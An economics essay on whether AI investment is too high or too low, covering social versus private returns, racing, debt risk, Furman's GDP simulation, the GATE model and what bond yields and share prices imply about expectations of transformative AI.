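An investment in AI can lose money for its owners and still benefit society, because other laboratories copy successful research and many users would pay more for AI than they are charged. Earlier work on research in general found social returns several times the cost. Investors who can't collect those benefits will invest less than would be best for society.

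Competition can have the opposite effect. Suppose two laboratories compete for a market that will bring the winner $100 billion in profit. Each has an even chance of winning, so each is willing to spend up to $50 billion, for a combined total of up to $100 billion. If one laboratory alone could have built the same product for $20 billion, the other $80 billion would pay for duplicated work and perhaps an earlier launch. Van Nieuwerburgh cites recent research on the AI investment race that finds competition for future profits can produce exceptionally large investment even when the outcome is very uncertain.

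Private investors also have an incentive to spend too much because outsiders bear some of the harm. That harm includes cyberattacks and the risk of catastrophe, and AI investment could also cause a financial crisis. In his March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh says that debt often finances 70–80% of data centre buildings and power infrastructure. If a building is worth $100 million and has $75 million of debt, a 20% fall in its value wipes out 80% of the owner's stake. A fall of more than 25% leaves the lender with a loss. Because complicated financing structures hide who has lent to whom, losses could spread to people who never chose to invest in AI.

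Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and brings its owners $9 billion, of which $3 billion is profit taken from rivals. Its customers gain $4 billion beyond what they pay, and other researchers learn something worth $2 billion. The owners lose money, but the total benefit to society is $12 billion, so the project is worth building. If it also adds $3 billion to the world's losses from cybercrime, the benefit falls to $9 billion and the project isn't worth building. Nobody has good estimates of these amounts for AI, so knowing that private and social returns differ doesn't tell us whether to invest more or less.

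Society may also keep something useful after investors lose their money. The economist Diane Coyle, quoted in The Indian Express, says a bust would be tolerable if it left behind the infrastructure that later productivity gains need. Trains kept running after the Panic of 1873 bankrupted railway owners. But a railway lasts for decades, while about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is equipment that may be obsolete in five or six years. The buildings and grid connections are more comparable to a railway, but they make up less than a third of the cost.

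### The buildout's effect on output so far

The spending also adds to demand, but this should not be counted as an early return. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated the effect in November with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's large model of the American economy. Investment in data centres and their equipment was about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, it exceeded its 2015 to 2022 trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman ran the model with and without that extra investment.

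Furman estimated that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3% and lowered unemployment by about 0.1 percentage points. Furman assumed that 75% of the extra spending goes to imports, which don't add to American output. The remaining spending on domestic production equals 0.33% of GDP, close to the total effect in the model. In the model, the Federal Reserve also raises interest rates in response to higher demand, which holds back housing and other investment.

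Rising share prices had a similar effect, because people who feel richer spend more. Together, the buildout and the stock market boom had raised GDP by about 0.6%. If both disappeared, growth in the model would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, well short of a recession. However, a model estimated on past decades may not capture a panic among lenders, and Furman treats its result as one of several estimates needed.

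The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI, so it can't show whether the investment was worthwhile. Building empty data centres would raise demand in much the same way. An article published by the IMF (2026) points out that GDP statistics count the huge capital outlays immediately but miss some of the later productivity benefits. GDP figures are therefore poor evidence of whether the investment will pay off.

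### What the gap with GATE can show

The gap could mean that the world invests far too little, that the model is wrong, or that investors doubt a payoff the planner assumes. The size of the gap doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because a badly wrong model would also produce a large gap.

Underinvestment is the explanation that would support spending trillions more. Suppose that investors just break even on the last dollar at $800 billion a year, and that society gains five times as much from that dollar as they do. If doubling investment halves the return on the last dollar, the best level for society is five times as high, or $4 trillion a year. If the return falls only with the square root of investment, the best level is 25 times as high, or $20 trillion a year. The same fivefold difference could therefore justify either a large increase or something close to GATE's figure,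 depending on how quickly returns fall.

The lower answer seems more likely. A fivefold difference is plausible for research, but much of the money buys chips to serve paying customers, which probably have smaller spillovers. Returns may also fall quickly when spending rises fast, since chips and electricity are already scarce. The example also leaves out races and harms, which would reduce the best level of spending further.

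Private investors couldn't have matched the planner's spending. Under the assumptions of the campus example, investing $25 trillion in one year would require about $11.5 trillion a year in revenue from customers, over a hundred times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn now. If that spending was worth making, governments would have had to pay for much of it.

GATE's growth forecasts can't settle the matter either. GATE predicts 23% growth in 2027 only if the world makes the investment chosen by the model's planner. The world hasn't made that investment, so ordinary growth in 2027 won't refute the model. A better test would be whether AI takes over tasks at the rate GATE predicts for the compute firms have actually bought.

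### What prices in financial markets reveal

If investors' doubts explain the gap, asset prices should reflect them. Share prices suggest that investors expect a lot from AI but not a transformed economy. Furman reports that seven companies tied to the buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's launch. According to The Indian Express, JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia's valuation alone would require American productivity to grow by 3–5% a year for a decade, whereas the Congressional Budget Office expects 1.75%.

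These prices can change quickly. Some current and prospective investors cut their valuation of Anthropic from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Share prices also measure only the profits that owners expect to keep, so they could be high because a company is expected to have a monopoly, or low because its customers are expected to get nearly all the benefit.

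Interest rates don't have that problem, because they depend on what people expect for the whole economy. *AGI and the EMH* (2023), by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, used them to test whether markets expected transformative AI. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Long-term real interest rates (after inflation) were low, so the paper concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI within about 30 years.

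In the standard model without uncertainty, the real interest rate is:

r = β + η × g

Here β and η mean the same as in GATE's welfare function, and g is the expected growth of consumption. With GATE's η of 1.45, raising expected growth from 2% to 20% adds 26 percentage points to the interest rate. Morgan Stanley puts the big technology firms' overall cost of capital at about 8%, so lenders aren't confident of such fast growth.

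Investors could still think explosive growth has a real chance of happening. Suppose there is a 10% chance that within ten years people become so rich that a dollar from a maturing bond is worth almost nothing to them. A ten-year bond then loses at most 10% of its value today, which raises its yield by about one percentage point. For a 30-year bond, the effect is about a third of a point. Many other things move interest rates by that much, so the interest-rate test can rule out widespread confidence in explosive growth but not a 10% chance of it.

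Critics also argue that workers who fear for their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down, and that traders who think the market is wrong have little reason to correct it if their bet pays off only when everyone is rich or dead. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examined bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average, whereas rising expectations of explosive growth should raise them. The fall could mean that investors expected slower growth, or that they saw extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely, but there were too few releases to tell which.

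*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* instead works out how much growth companies must expect to justify their investment, assuming that they maximise their value. They must expect 5 to 58 percentage points of additional cumulative GDP growth by 2030, and long-run growth of about 7% a year with a great deal of risk. In this model, safe interest rates rise by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points. People value safe assets more when the future is riskier, which offsets most of the upward pressure on rates.

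So modest interest rates are compatible with high expectations for AI. But the method can't show that those expectations are right, because it infers them from spending that may itself be unwise. It would also overestimate expectations where companies spend to compete, because a company that builds data centres mainly to keep customers from a rival may spend as much as one that expects AI to transform the economy.
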